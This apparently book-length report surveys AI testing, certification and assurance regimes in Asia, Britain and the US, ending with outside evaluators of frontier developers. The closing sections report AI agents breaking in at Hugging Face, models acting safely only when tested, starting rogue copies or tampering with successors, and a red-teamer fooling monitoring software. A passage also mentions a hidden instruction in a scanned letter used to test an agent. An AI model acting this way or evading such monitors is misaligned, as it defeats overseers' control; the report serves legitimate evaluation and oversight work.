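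The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), also under the industry ministry, writes standards and tests against them. In December 2023 it announced that models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 were the first to pass its conformity test for large models. According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), its experts also serve as convenor and secretary of the ISO/IEC working group responsible for TS 4213, which defines recall and precision for classifiers.

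In China, testers can use SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), a national standard with metrics for how well large models understand and generate content. The standard is recommended, so developers need not follow it unless a law or contract refers to it. The industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies planned more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, according to the ministry's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024).

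### The 2026 guidelines on AI measurement

In May 2026, SAMR and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, issued guidelines on metrology, the science of measurement, for AI (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building*, 2026). The guidelines address whether two laboratories following the same standard would get the same number. They cover 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport (Dai, *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设*, 2026). The plan is to build national centres, develop reference equipment, and assemble reference and test datasets.

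The programme aims to make AI performance traceable in the way that weights are. An inspector checks a shop's scales with a weight that a laboratory has compared with a more accurate one, and so on up to the national standard, with a known uncertainty at each step. In AI, a reference dataset would take the place of the weight. The programme is also an attempt to answer Delaborde's question about units of measurement.

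A dataset is a less durable reference than a physical weight used for calibration, because it becomes less useful for testing once developers train on it. Dai reports that the datasets should be used for both training and evaluation, so the centres would have to keep training and test data separate and replace test data that leak. For now the guidelines are a plan for research and construction. SAMR intends to build the centres and start with pilots in market regulation and healthcare.

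### Security assessment of public generative services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs a separate, compulsory procedure for chatbots offered to the Chinese public. Under rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body, which needs neither CNAS accreditation nor the CMA qualification. The provider then submits the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords, and officials decide whether to accept the filing. Often, therefore, no third party is involved. CESI counted 401 registered generative models by June 2025, more than 70% of them built for particular industries.

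The regulator's technical guidance of February 2024, which preceded the current national standard, requires assessors to ask a model at least 1,000 questions. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. These thresholds apply to the observed percentages, with no allowance for sampling error. A model that scores exactly 90% on 1,000 questions has a 95% Wilson interval of about 88% to 92%, so its true rate may well be below the pass mark.

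In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, its translation of the later national standard, Georgetown University's research centre CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures while companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The rules are likely to extend to agents. In 2026 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) commissioned a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications, whereas the standard for testing large models is only recommended.

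### South Korea

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), South Korea's main standards body for information technology, is also one of the country's main software testers. It tests ordinary software for a government-backed quality mark called Good Software. Since late 2023 it has also run Certification of AI Trustworthiness, a voluntary scheme in which assessors examine how a maker manages risk, data and the model throughout development and use. This is more like an audit than the laboratory test of the triage tool.

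The Korea Laboratory Accreditation Scheme (KOLAS), run by the government's standards agency, accredits testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. TTA has KOLAS accreditation for testing, but customers may need to ask whether it covers a particular AI test.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, encourages certification without requiring it. Under Article 30, the science ministry may support voluntary verification and certification, for instance by paying for equipment and training staff. Companies that develop or provide "high-impact" AI, which includes uses in healthcare, hiring and lending, must make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand. State bodies seeking to use such AI must give priority consideration to products that have it. This gives a certified triage tool an advantage when a public hospital is choosing between products, so vendors that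 depend on public customers may feel they have to get certified.

Article 30 does not specify which certificates qualify or what accreditation a certifier needs. The benefit to a hospital therefore depends on the quality of the schemes that officials recognise. Developers of models above a computing threshold must also assess and reduce risks, but they do this themselves and report to the ministry. In November 2024, South Korea also opened an AI Safety Institute within ETRI, a public research institute, to evaluate advanced models.

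### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology, published a guide to evaluating AI safety that September. The guide lists ten aspects of safety, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, robustness and data quality. A companion guide explains red teaming. The institute wrote both mainly for people who manage the development or supply of AI systems, so companies usually evaluate their own systems.

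The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research organisation, has published guidelines on the quality of machine learning since 2020. Developers assign a system a level based on what could go wrong in use. For the triage tool, the risk of missing a heart attack would call for a high level of safety. The level determines how thoroughly the developer must check the system's internal properties, such as whether the training data cover every important group of patients and whether small changes to a note alter the result. A third party can use these criteria in an audit, although AIST does not certify products against them.

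Companies in Japan can buy outside evaluation commercially. The Japan Accreditation Board, a private foundation, and IAJapan, part of a government institute, both accredit laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. Companies can also have their AI management systems certified against ISO/IEC 42001. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI research and use and relies on companies to cooperate. It does not require certification or impose fines. Of the four governments, Japan's does the least to give industry a single recognised report.

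### Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI Evaluation Center in December 2023. The centre assesses AI products and systems, beginning with language models, for ten properties: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. Laboratories can measure some of these much better than others. They can report accuracy as the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, but to assess accountability an evaluator has to use documents and interviews to establish who in the company answers for a mistake.

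The Taiwan Accreditation Foundation accredits laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, and a buyer should check the foundation's certificate as well as the centre's report. Testing at the centre is voluntary. The AI Basic Act, which Taiwan's legislature passed in December 2025, sets principles for government policy and contains no general requirement that AI products pass a test before sale.

### Can a state laboratory be a third party?

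A laboratory under a ministry is not independent of the state, as critics point out, but ISO's definition of a third party requires independence from the product's provider and users, not from the state. A public laboratory with no shareholders may meet that definition better than a company that wants more work from the vendor. France's LNE is also a public body. Foreign assessors evaluate the accreditation bodies CNAS and KOLAS and their counterparts.

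The reply works well when a private company makes the product and the laboratory counts missed emergencies, but it is weaker when the state owns the provider. In *引领人工智能时代,天翼云息壤智算一体机获信通院权威认证* (2025), Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of state-owned China Telecom, advertises that one of its machines passed three CAICT tests. The laboratory and the company answer to different parts of the government, and nothing suggests that the results were wrong, but the state had an interest in both.

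A further problem is that CAICT tests AI products while also writing standards, advising companies on AI and helping to draft government policy. According to its catalogue, it has had a leading part in drafting 17 national and 112 ministerial policy documents since 2013. An institute that has promoted a technology in a national plan may find it awkward to report that the technology works badly. SAMR's draft bars experts who assess a laboratory from also advising it, but for the laboratory's own work it requires only a management system that protects independence. The EU's limits on consultancy by notified bodies are stricter.

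The objection is strongest for political content. China's security assessment covers violations of "core socialist values", so the state decides which answers are correct. A laboratory could accurately measure how often a chatbot complies, but a foreign buyer would learn little from this about whether the answers are true.

Changing a laboratory's ownership would solve only part of this problem. Shanghai plans to turn more of its public testing institutes into companies, according to the Shanghai Quality Work Leading Group Office's *上海市2026年促进检验检测认证行业高质量发展重点任务安排* (2026). That would loosen their ties to government departments but make them depend more on customers' fees. Publishing the methods and letting an outside laboratory repeat a sample of the tests would reassure a sceptical buyer more than a change of ownership would.

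### The four systems compared

The table leaves out approval by health regulators, which all four governments require for riskier medical software in addition to anything listed here.

| | Who tests | What they test | Who recognises the evaluator | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI products | Public institutes such as CAICT, CESI and CSTC, and private laboratories | Function, performance, capability and safety of models, platforms and devices | CNAS for competence; market regulators for CMA, in listed fields only | Generally no |
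| China: public generative services | The provider or a body it hires, before officials review the filing | Training data, generated content and refusals | No accreditation needed | Yes, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| South Korea | TTA and other laboratories; the AI Safety Institute for advanced models | Software quality and the trustworthiness of AI systems | KOLAS, for testing laboratories | No, but providers of high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain certification |
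| Japan | Mostly developers and providers, using public guidance; private certifiers for management systems | The safety institute's ten aspects, AIST's quality criteria, company management | Japan Accreditation Board and IAJapan, for laboratories | No |
| Taiwan | The AI Evaluation Center and testing laboratories | Ten properties, starting with language models | Taiwan Accreditation Foundation, for laboratories | No |

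## Voluntary certification and assurance markets

Most AI products fall outside the EU's compulsory assessments and China's filing rules. Vendors who buy an outside evaluation of such a product usually do so because a customer, insurer or investor has asked for one. In Britain, and among accountants generally, this business is called assurance. The term covers tests, audits, certificates and any other evidence that justifies confidence in a system or the organisation behind it.

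### The case for letting buyers and insurers lead

Supporters of voluntary certification argue that testing methods are too unsettled to write into law. Testers of language models still disagree about how to score a summary, and a law that prescribed one method would be hard to change. A private scheme can revise its tests every few months, and several schemes can try different methods at once. If one scheme works badly, the damage is limited to its customers.

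Certificates might also correct a fault in the market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so pay less for all of them. Suppose a good triage tool is worth £100,000 to a hospital and a poor one £20,000, and half the tools on sale are poor. A hospital that can't tell them apart should pay no more than the average, £60,000. If a good tool costs £80,000 to build and support, its maker stops selling it, only poor tools remain, and the price falls to £20,000. If the maker could buy a certificate for £10,000 that poor tools can't get, it could charge up to £100,000 and make a profit of up to £10,000.

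Vendors could publish their own test results more cheaply, but nobody has verified such figures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also point out that a vendor that lists its product's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and potential plaintiffs. Investors have trouble judging vendors too. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the same paper cites, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

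An insurer has a more direct reason to want accurate tests, because it pays when an insured product fails. Fortune (2025) describes the plans of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells standards, audits and liability cover for AI agents. AIUC hopes to follow two precedents. UL, the American product-testing company, grew out of the insurance industry to test electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash tests. However, the US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979 and the insurers' own institute started its ratings only in 1995, which weakens the car example.

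Insurers care mainly about harm that leads to claims. If a triage tool makes thousands of patients wait an hour longer, few will sue, so an insurer has little reason to measure the delay. Insurers may also decide that excluding AI from their policies is cheaper than testing it.

### Certifying the organisation

The most widely recognised certificate in this market is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls its AI. A certificate attests that the organisation runs such a system within a stated scope, but does not certify its AI products. Companies that build AI and companies that only use it can both be certified.

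Auditors normally assess a company in two stages before issuing a first certificate. They first read its documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and follow samples of work through the records, for instance from a nurse's complaint to the engineers' correction. They look for a policy backed by senior managers, a risk assessment, a separate assessment of how each AI system could affect people and society, proof that staff are competent, and internal audits. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the recording of a system's operation, and the company may leave out a control if it justifies doing so in writing. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

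A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a poor product. Suppose the triage tool's vendor identifies missed emergencies as its main risk and sets a target of finding 90% of urgent patients. Its engineers test the tool on notes from the two hospitals that helped develop it, measure 92%, and file the results. They answer a nurse's complaint within the ten days their procedure allows. An auditor would find a reasoned target, a test and a record of each step, and could issue the certificate. The tool would still miss about one urgent patient in twelve and fall short of the hospital's 95% requirement, and it might do worse on notes from other hospitals. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum recall, so the auditor can ask why the vendor chose 90% but has no higher figure to hold it to.

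The auditors might not have looked at the triage tool. If the vendor has 12 AI products and the auditors pick three at random to follow through the records, the chance that the triage tool is among them is one in four. A hospital should therefore first read the scope on the certificate and then ask for test results.

The certificate is more useful as evidence of what happens after the sale. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that internal governance is fragile because companies can quietly cut it back. They cite Meta, which disbanded its responsible-AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics & Society division. If a certified vendor dissolves the team that handles complaints about the triage tool, the next surveillance auditor should ask who has taken over that work.

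ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general standard for management-system certifiers by setting out what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should calculate audit time. Some certifiers were accredited before then. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, which obtained its own the following May. The first went to Schellman, a firm that specialises in technology audits. In Britain, UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025. In Australia and New Zealand, certifiers can seek accreditation from JASANZ, according to NATA.

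NATA also mentions accredited certification against ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 38507. Both are guidance documents, the first on risk management and the second on the duties of governing bodies. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, they contain advice rather than requirements, so they give an auditor no definite criteria for passing or failing a company. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of a certificate that names either one alone.

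### Accountants and AI agents

On 19 October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a service that adds product tests to an examination of a company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

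SOC 2, the older half of the joint offering, is an examination in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects the data it handles for its customers. Under the AICPA's criteria, every examination covers security, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The criteria may therefore change soon after the joint offering starts.

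AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents that AIUC updates every quarter. Testers put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents and retest it at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Another assessor examines the company's policies and operating controls, a service that BSI sells as *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

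Suppose the hospital's colonoscopy summariser could also book the follow-up appointment. The accountant would sample the past six months' software changes and check that someone with authority had approved each one. AIUC's testers might hide an instruction in a scanned letter to see whether the agent obeyed it and sent out another patient's record. The hospital would still need to ask whether anyone had checked the recommended appointment dates against the medical guideline.

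Frequent testing suits products that change often. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait until the next test is about six and a half weeks with quarterly testing and 26 weeks with yearly testing. But an agent updated weekly may go through a dozen versions between quarterly tests, and the certificate stays valid for all of them.

AIUC's independence is open to question. It writes the standard, authorises the auditors and runs the technical tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC staff also look for gaps at the start and help the company seeking certification to close them, in a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. A notified body in the EU could not advise a provider in this way on a product it was assessing. AIUC also sells insurance, which gives it a reason to find faults, but the strength of that reason depends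 on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

Companies are adopting the label anyway. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, lists the coding tool Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among the certified. KPMG has also obtained a certificate for one of its own AI products and joined the consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. Their participation keeps the tests focused on large buyers' concerns, but some people advising on the standard now work for companies that have to meet it.

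The AICPA and CPA Canada argue that accountants are well suited to AI assurance in a joint publication, announced in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). Accountants have rules on independence and evidence that most AI testers lack. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, can already apply to AI. It leaves open whether the standard is sufficient.

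Following ISAE 3000 probably isn't enough to assess an AI system, since an accountant can follow it perfectly without knowing which attacks work on a language model. Desai (2026) similarly argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells both technical evaluation and assurance.

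### The British plan for an assurance profession

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has tried to raise the standard of AI assessors. According to its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies sold AI assurance in the country in 2024, employing an estimated 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. These figures overstate the market for independent evaluation, because third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the AI assurance market. Much of the rest consists of tools and services that companies use to check their own systems.

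DSIT expects the AI assurance market to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Ten months earlier, the department's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) gave a figure of £6.53 billion for the same year, or growth of about 18% a year. Both forecasts are still in use. An announcement by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, gives the higher figure but also quotes an official of the trade association techUK on sixfold growth, which fits the lower one. Such a wide gap suggests that neither forecast is a good basis for planning.

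The first obstacle in DSIT's roadmap is quality, because customers cannot judge what they are buying. Some organisations already certify people's competence in AI assurance, but none had UKAS accreditation. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The Forum reviewed only 18 tools, mostly from governments and international bodies, so its finding is weak evidence about commercial products.

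Assurance firms also struggle to hire. An AI auditor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and the client's industry, and there is no obvious training course. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

Even skilled auditors have trouble getting the information they need. Depending on the job, they may need the training data, the model's parameters, records of changes or only the governance documents. Clients worry about exposing trade secrets and sometimes have not kept the records. DSIT suggests guidelines on what to share, and secure environments where auditors can test a model without taking a copy. It lists innovation as a fourth obstacle because testing firms see little of how developers build new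 systems and have few places to do research with them.

DSIT considered three ways of raising quality. It excluded the certification of AI products themselves.

| Option | Who or what gets the recognition | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual | Firms can show that qualified people do the work | Needs courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
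| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | Customers get consistent work from different firms | Slow, costly and hard to update; may suggest a consensus that does not exist |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | A mark of competence that also counts abroad | Too few standards to assess firms against |

DSIT chose the professional route for the near term. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of a job. The methods are also still changing, and a firm with a certified process might have to apply again to adopt a better test, while a trained person could soon start using it. DSIT also considered the experience of cybersecurity, where certifying security products under the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

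The lack of settled methods also makes professional certification difficult. To judge whether a candidate can audit a triage tool, an examiner needs an agreed idea of a good audit. DSIT partly concedes this and says that a regulator for the profession may be premature. It decided to begin with a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Singapore accredited testing firms in 2026 despite similar gaps in its standards.

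Progress has been slow. The consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, with a first term of one year. BCS leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The consortium is due to develop the code and the skills framework, and to work out what information clients should give auditors. This work is meant to prepare for a later professional certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Three months later, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems.

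DSIT had also promised an £11 million innovation fund, with applications to open in spring 2026. The main result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL runs and calls a cornerstone of the fund. The government gave NPL the contract without a competition. It is worth £10.5 million before tax, according to Find a Tender (2026), and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. If the money comes out of the £11 million, very little remains for the smaller firms the fund was supposed to help. In September, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise when it opened for applications. The centre may still be a sensible purchase, because it is meant to develop performance measures that every assurance firm could use but no single firm has much reason to pay for.

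### What an assurance professional might do

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a prototype of the kind of procedure such a profession would need. It has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage of a system's life. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group involved, from managers and developers to users and the people the system affects. A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor uses it to grade both the work and its results. The last part is a template for the assessor's report and recommendations, modelled on assurance in business accounting.

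For the triage tool, an assessor might learn from the matrix that someone should check the tool's recall each month. The hospital's IT manager might say in an interview that the vendor does this, while the vendor says the hospital does. A laboratory running the tool on 2,000 notes would not discover that nobody was checking. The assessor would also read the test results, because the framework covers outcomes as well as procedures. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find the same gap, but would be examining the whole company.

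The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, one that a large private firm used to tag business documents for further processing and one that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, works in different organisations and reveals problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need to be able to adapt the procedure, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

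This is a modest test. The people who applied the framework had designed it, so the two cases are weak evidence of how well others could apply it. The six experts judged how useful it seemed without using it on a system of their own. No other team examined the two systems using a different method, and Kim and colleagues accept that a one-off audit might have found similar problems. They expect a standard procedure to make results comparable between systems, but showing this would take many more cases. They do not claim to have shown that better procedures cause better outcomes.

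### Laboratories for health care

An assessor of medical AI needs patients' records and clinicians to label them. In December 2023, Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues proposed in the journal JAMA that the United States set up a national network of assurance laboratories for health AI. Developers could have a product tested on data from several hospitals, and small hospitals could use the results. Two co-authors were federal officials, one from the Food and Drug Administration and one from the office that oversees health information technology.

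The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital groups, Microsoft and Google, took up the plan. In October 2024 it published draft rules for certifying the laboratories. The draft drew on ISO/IEC 17025 and required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

Opponents objected mainly to who would run the laboratories. Several hospital groups in the coalition develop AI or partner with companies that do, so they could have ended up judging products that competed with their own. At a congressional hearing in 2024, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the plan showed signs of attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that bind it. The two federal officials gave up their non-voting seats on the coalition's board that year. In 2025, leaders of the Trump administration's health department publicly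 distanced themselves from the coalition and complained that established companies could use it to keep out start-ups.

There was also a technical objection that a laboratory's average result can hide poor performance at individual hospitals. Suppose a laboratory tests the triage tool on notes from five hospitals and finds recalls of 97%, 96%, 95%, 97% and 90%. The average is 95%, which meets the requirement, but the tool would miss one urgent patient in ten at a hospital like the fifth. Shah and a co-author of the laboratory proposal had argued in *Nature Medicine* a few months earlier that repeated local validation should replace external validation of health AI.

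The plan did not produce a national network with official standing. The coalition approved a few private validators, and other laboratories, such as the one at UMass Chan Medical School, work independently of any national scheme. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on how hospitals should use AI, with a voluntary certification to follow. The coalition had thus shifted its focus from testing products to examining the organisations that use them, as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do.

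The critics were right about the conflict of interest, and disclosure alone would not have removed it. But the large hospital groups also hold much of the best test data, and hospitals and clinics that cannot afford local testing cannot rely on it instead. The London hospital that tested the embolism program ran out of radiologists and money after re-reading 200 scans, and a rural clinic has far fewer resources. A network that held the hospitals' data but employed its own testers would have addressed much of the objection.

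### Choosing the easiest label

A vendor that can choose among labels has a reason to choose the easiest one to get, especially since it normally pays the assessor. In the earlier example, a £10,000 certificate kept the good triage tool on the market because poor tools could not get it. Suppose another scheme sells a lenient certificate for £5,000 and hospitals treat the two alike. Every vendor buys the cheaper one, hospitals again cannot tell the tools apart, and the price returns to £60,000. If a poor tool costs £15,000 to make, its vendor earns £40,000 after paying for the certificate. The maker of the good tool would lose £25,000, so it leaves the market.

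Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites. An automated service that looked for spam and harmful downloads rated the sites with the seal untrustworthy more than twice as often as the others. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe's lenient requirements and to dubious sites having the most to gain from a seal. In 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases. Yet sites with a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so a voluntary label can work if it is hard enough to get.

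Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS can catch a certifier that skips its surveillance audits, as TRUSTe did, but they cannot stop a vendor from choosing an easier standard, or from getting a certificate for its safest product and displaying the logo beside the others. Under AIUC-1, a vendor with several agents decides which of them to submit.

Large buyers can do more to discourage vendors from choosing easier schemes by agreeing on which labels they accept. Some companies already hold several labels. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for audit firms, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. If the security leaders in AIUC's consortium all insisted on AIUC-1, a vendor would gain nothing from an easier scheme. But the market would then depend on a single private standard and lose much of the experimentation that was the reason for leaving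 evaluation to the market.

Buyers can avoid that by specifying the evidence they want and accepting it from any competent assessor. The hospital could ask in its tender for test results from an accredited laboratory that cover the version on offer, show at least 95% recall at a stated cut-off, and are broken down by subgroup. A vendor with a lenient certificate would then have to commission the test or lose the sale. Most small hospitals lack staff who could write such terms, but they could copy them from a larger hospital.

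## Outside evaluators of frontier AI developers

A hospital can require test results before it buys a triage tool, but it can hardly demand them from the developer of the model behind its chatbot, because it is one small customer among many. If such a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers.

Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. Their outside evaluators are specialist organisations and government institutes, which mostly negotiate terms with each company and work outside the accreditation chain. In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Since then, evaluators and developers have argued about what that promise means.

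### Why evaluators want to look inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release and questioned it much as a customer would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that companies use models internally, often long before release, and that a model with bad aims could start copies of itself on the company's computers or tamper with its successor. Its success would depend on the company's monitoring and permissions as well as on the model.

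Because models increasingly recognise tests, an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot easily tell a safe model from one that behaves well only because it is being tested. Evaluators have a better chance of telling them apart if they can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers or measure its internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) therefore asked in May for access to models' inner workings.

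Outsiders can't check the developers' own disclosures either. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their models' break-ins, nobody outside those companies could reproduce or verify what had happened.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits of the whole company. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit that wants such audits to become universal. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one part in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, tests might show that a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. That result would offer little assurance if a thief could copy the model's weights and train the refusals away, or if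 the company's own staff used a version that lacked them.

The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. In each area the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The results would also matter to buyers of products built on frontier models. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model. The firm that tested Changi General's report summariser, for instance, could not see how the model's developer had trained or protected it.

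### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Because "audit" can mean two weeks of work or a year's, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1 the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for every frontier developer. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

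A developer might claim, for example, that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An AAL-1 auditor could read a description of the monitoring system and try the system out. An AAL-2 auditor could also go through internal logs and interview the people who respond to the alarms. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that no agents were running on computers the company had left off its list. That requires an independent record of what the company's hardware is doing, and the tools for keeping one are still at the research stage.

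The paper proposes matching auditors' access to the level of assurance. Depending on the audit, they may examine the model's internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and records of how managers made decisions, and they may interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to see, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold. Unlike an AIUC-1 certificate, a finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

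Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme, with tiers and specialities, to decide which auditors are good enough. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit company accounts. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In their view, governments would need enough expertise and speed to do all of this work themselves.

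The levels are a useful way to describe an audit, but they remain a proposal, and no one has shown that two auditors would give the same audit the same level. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that would carry out or profit from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, AIUC is also one of AVERI's donors, although no donor provides most of its funding.

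### The main evaluators

Four organisations come up most often in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that began by measuring what AI agents can do on their own and now also assesses developers. Apollo Research looks mainly for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, comparing it with other recent OpenAI models and with earlier pre-release versions.

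The other two are public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to DSIT, the British technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which private evaluators seldom have. But government testers also depend on developers' cooperation, and they answer to governments that want their countries' AI industries to succeed.

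### What METR examined at Anthropic and elsewhere

METR's work for Anthropic shows how quickly evaluators' access has grown. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a document in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the confidential passages.

METR next assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), between February and March 2026 it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It assessed whether agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would try to start one, and whether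 the company's safeguards would stop them.

A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and played the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because those models had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. An outsider testing the released model through its public interface could not have made either finding.

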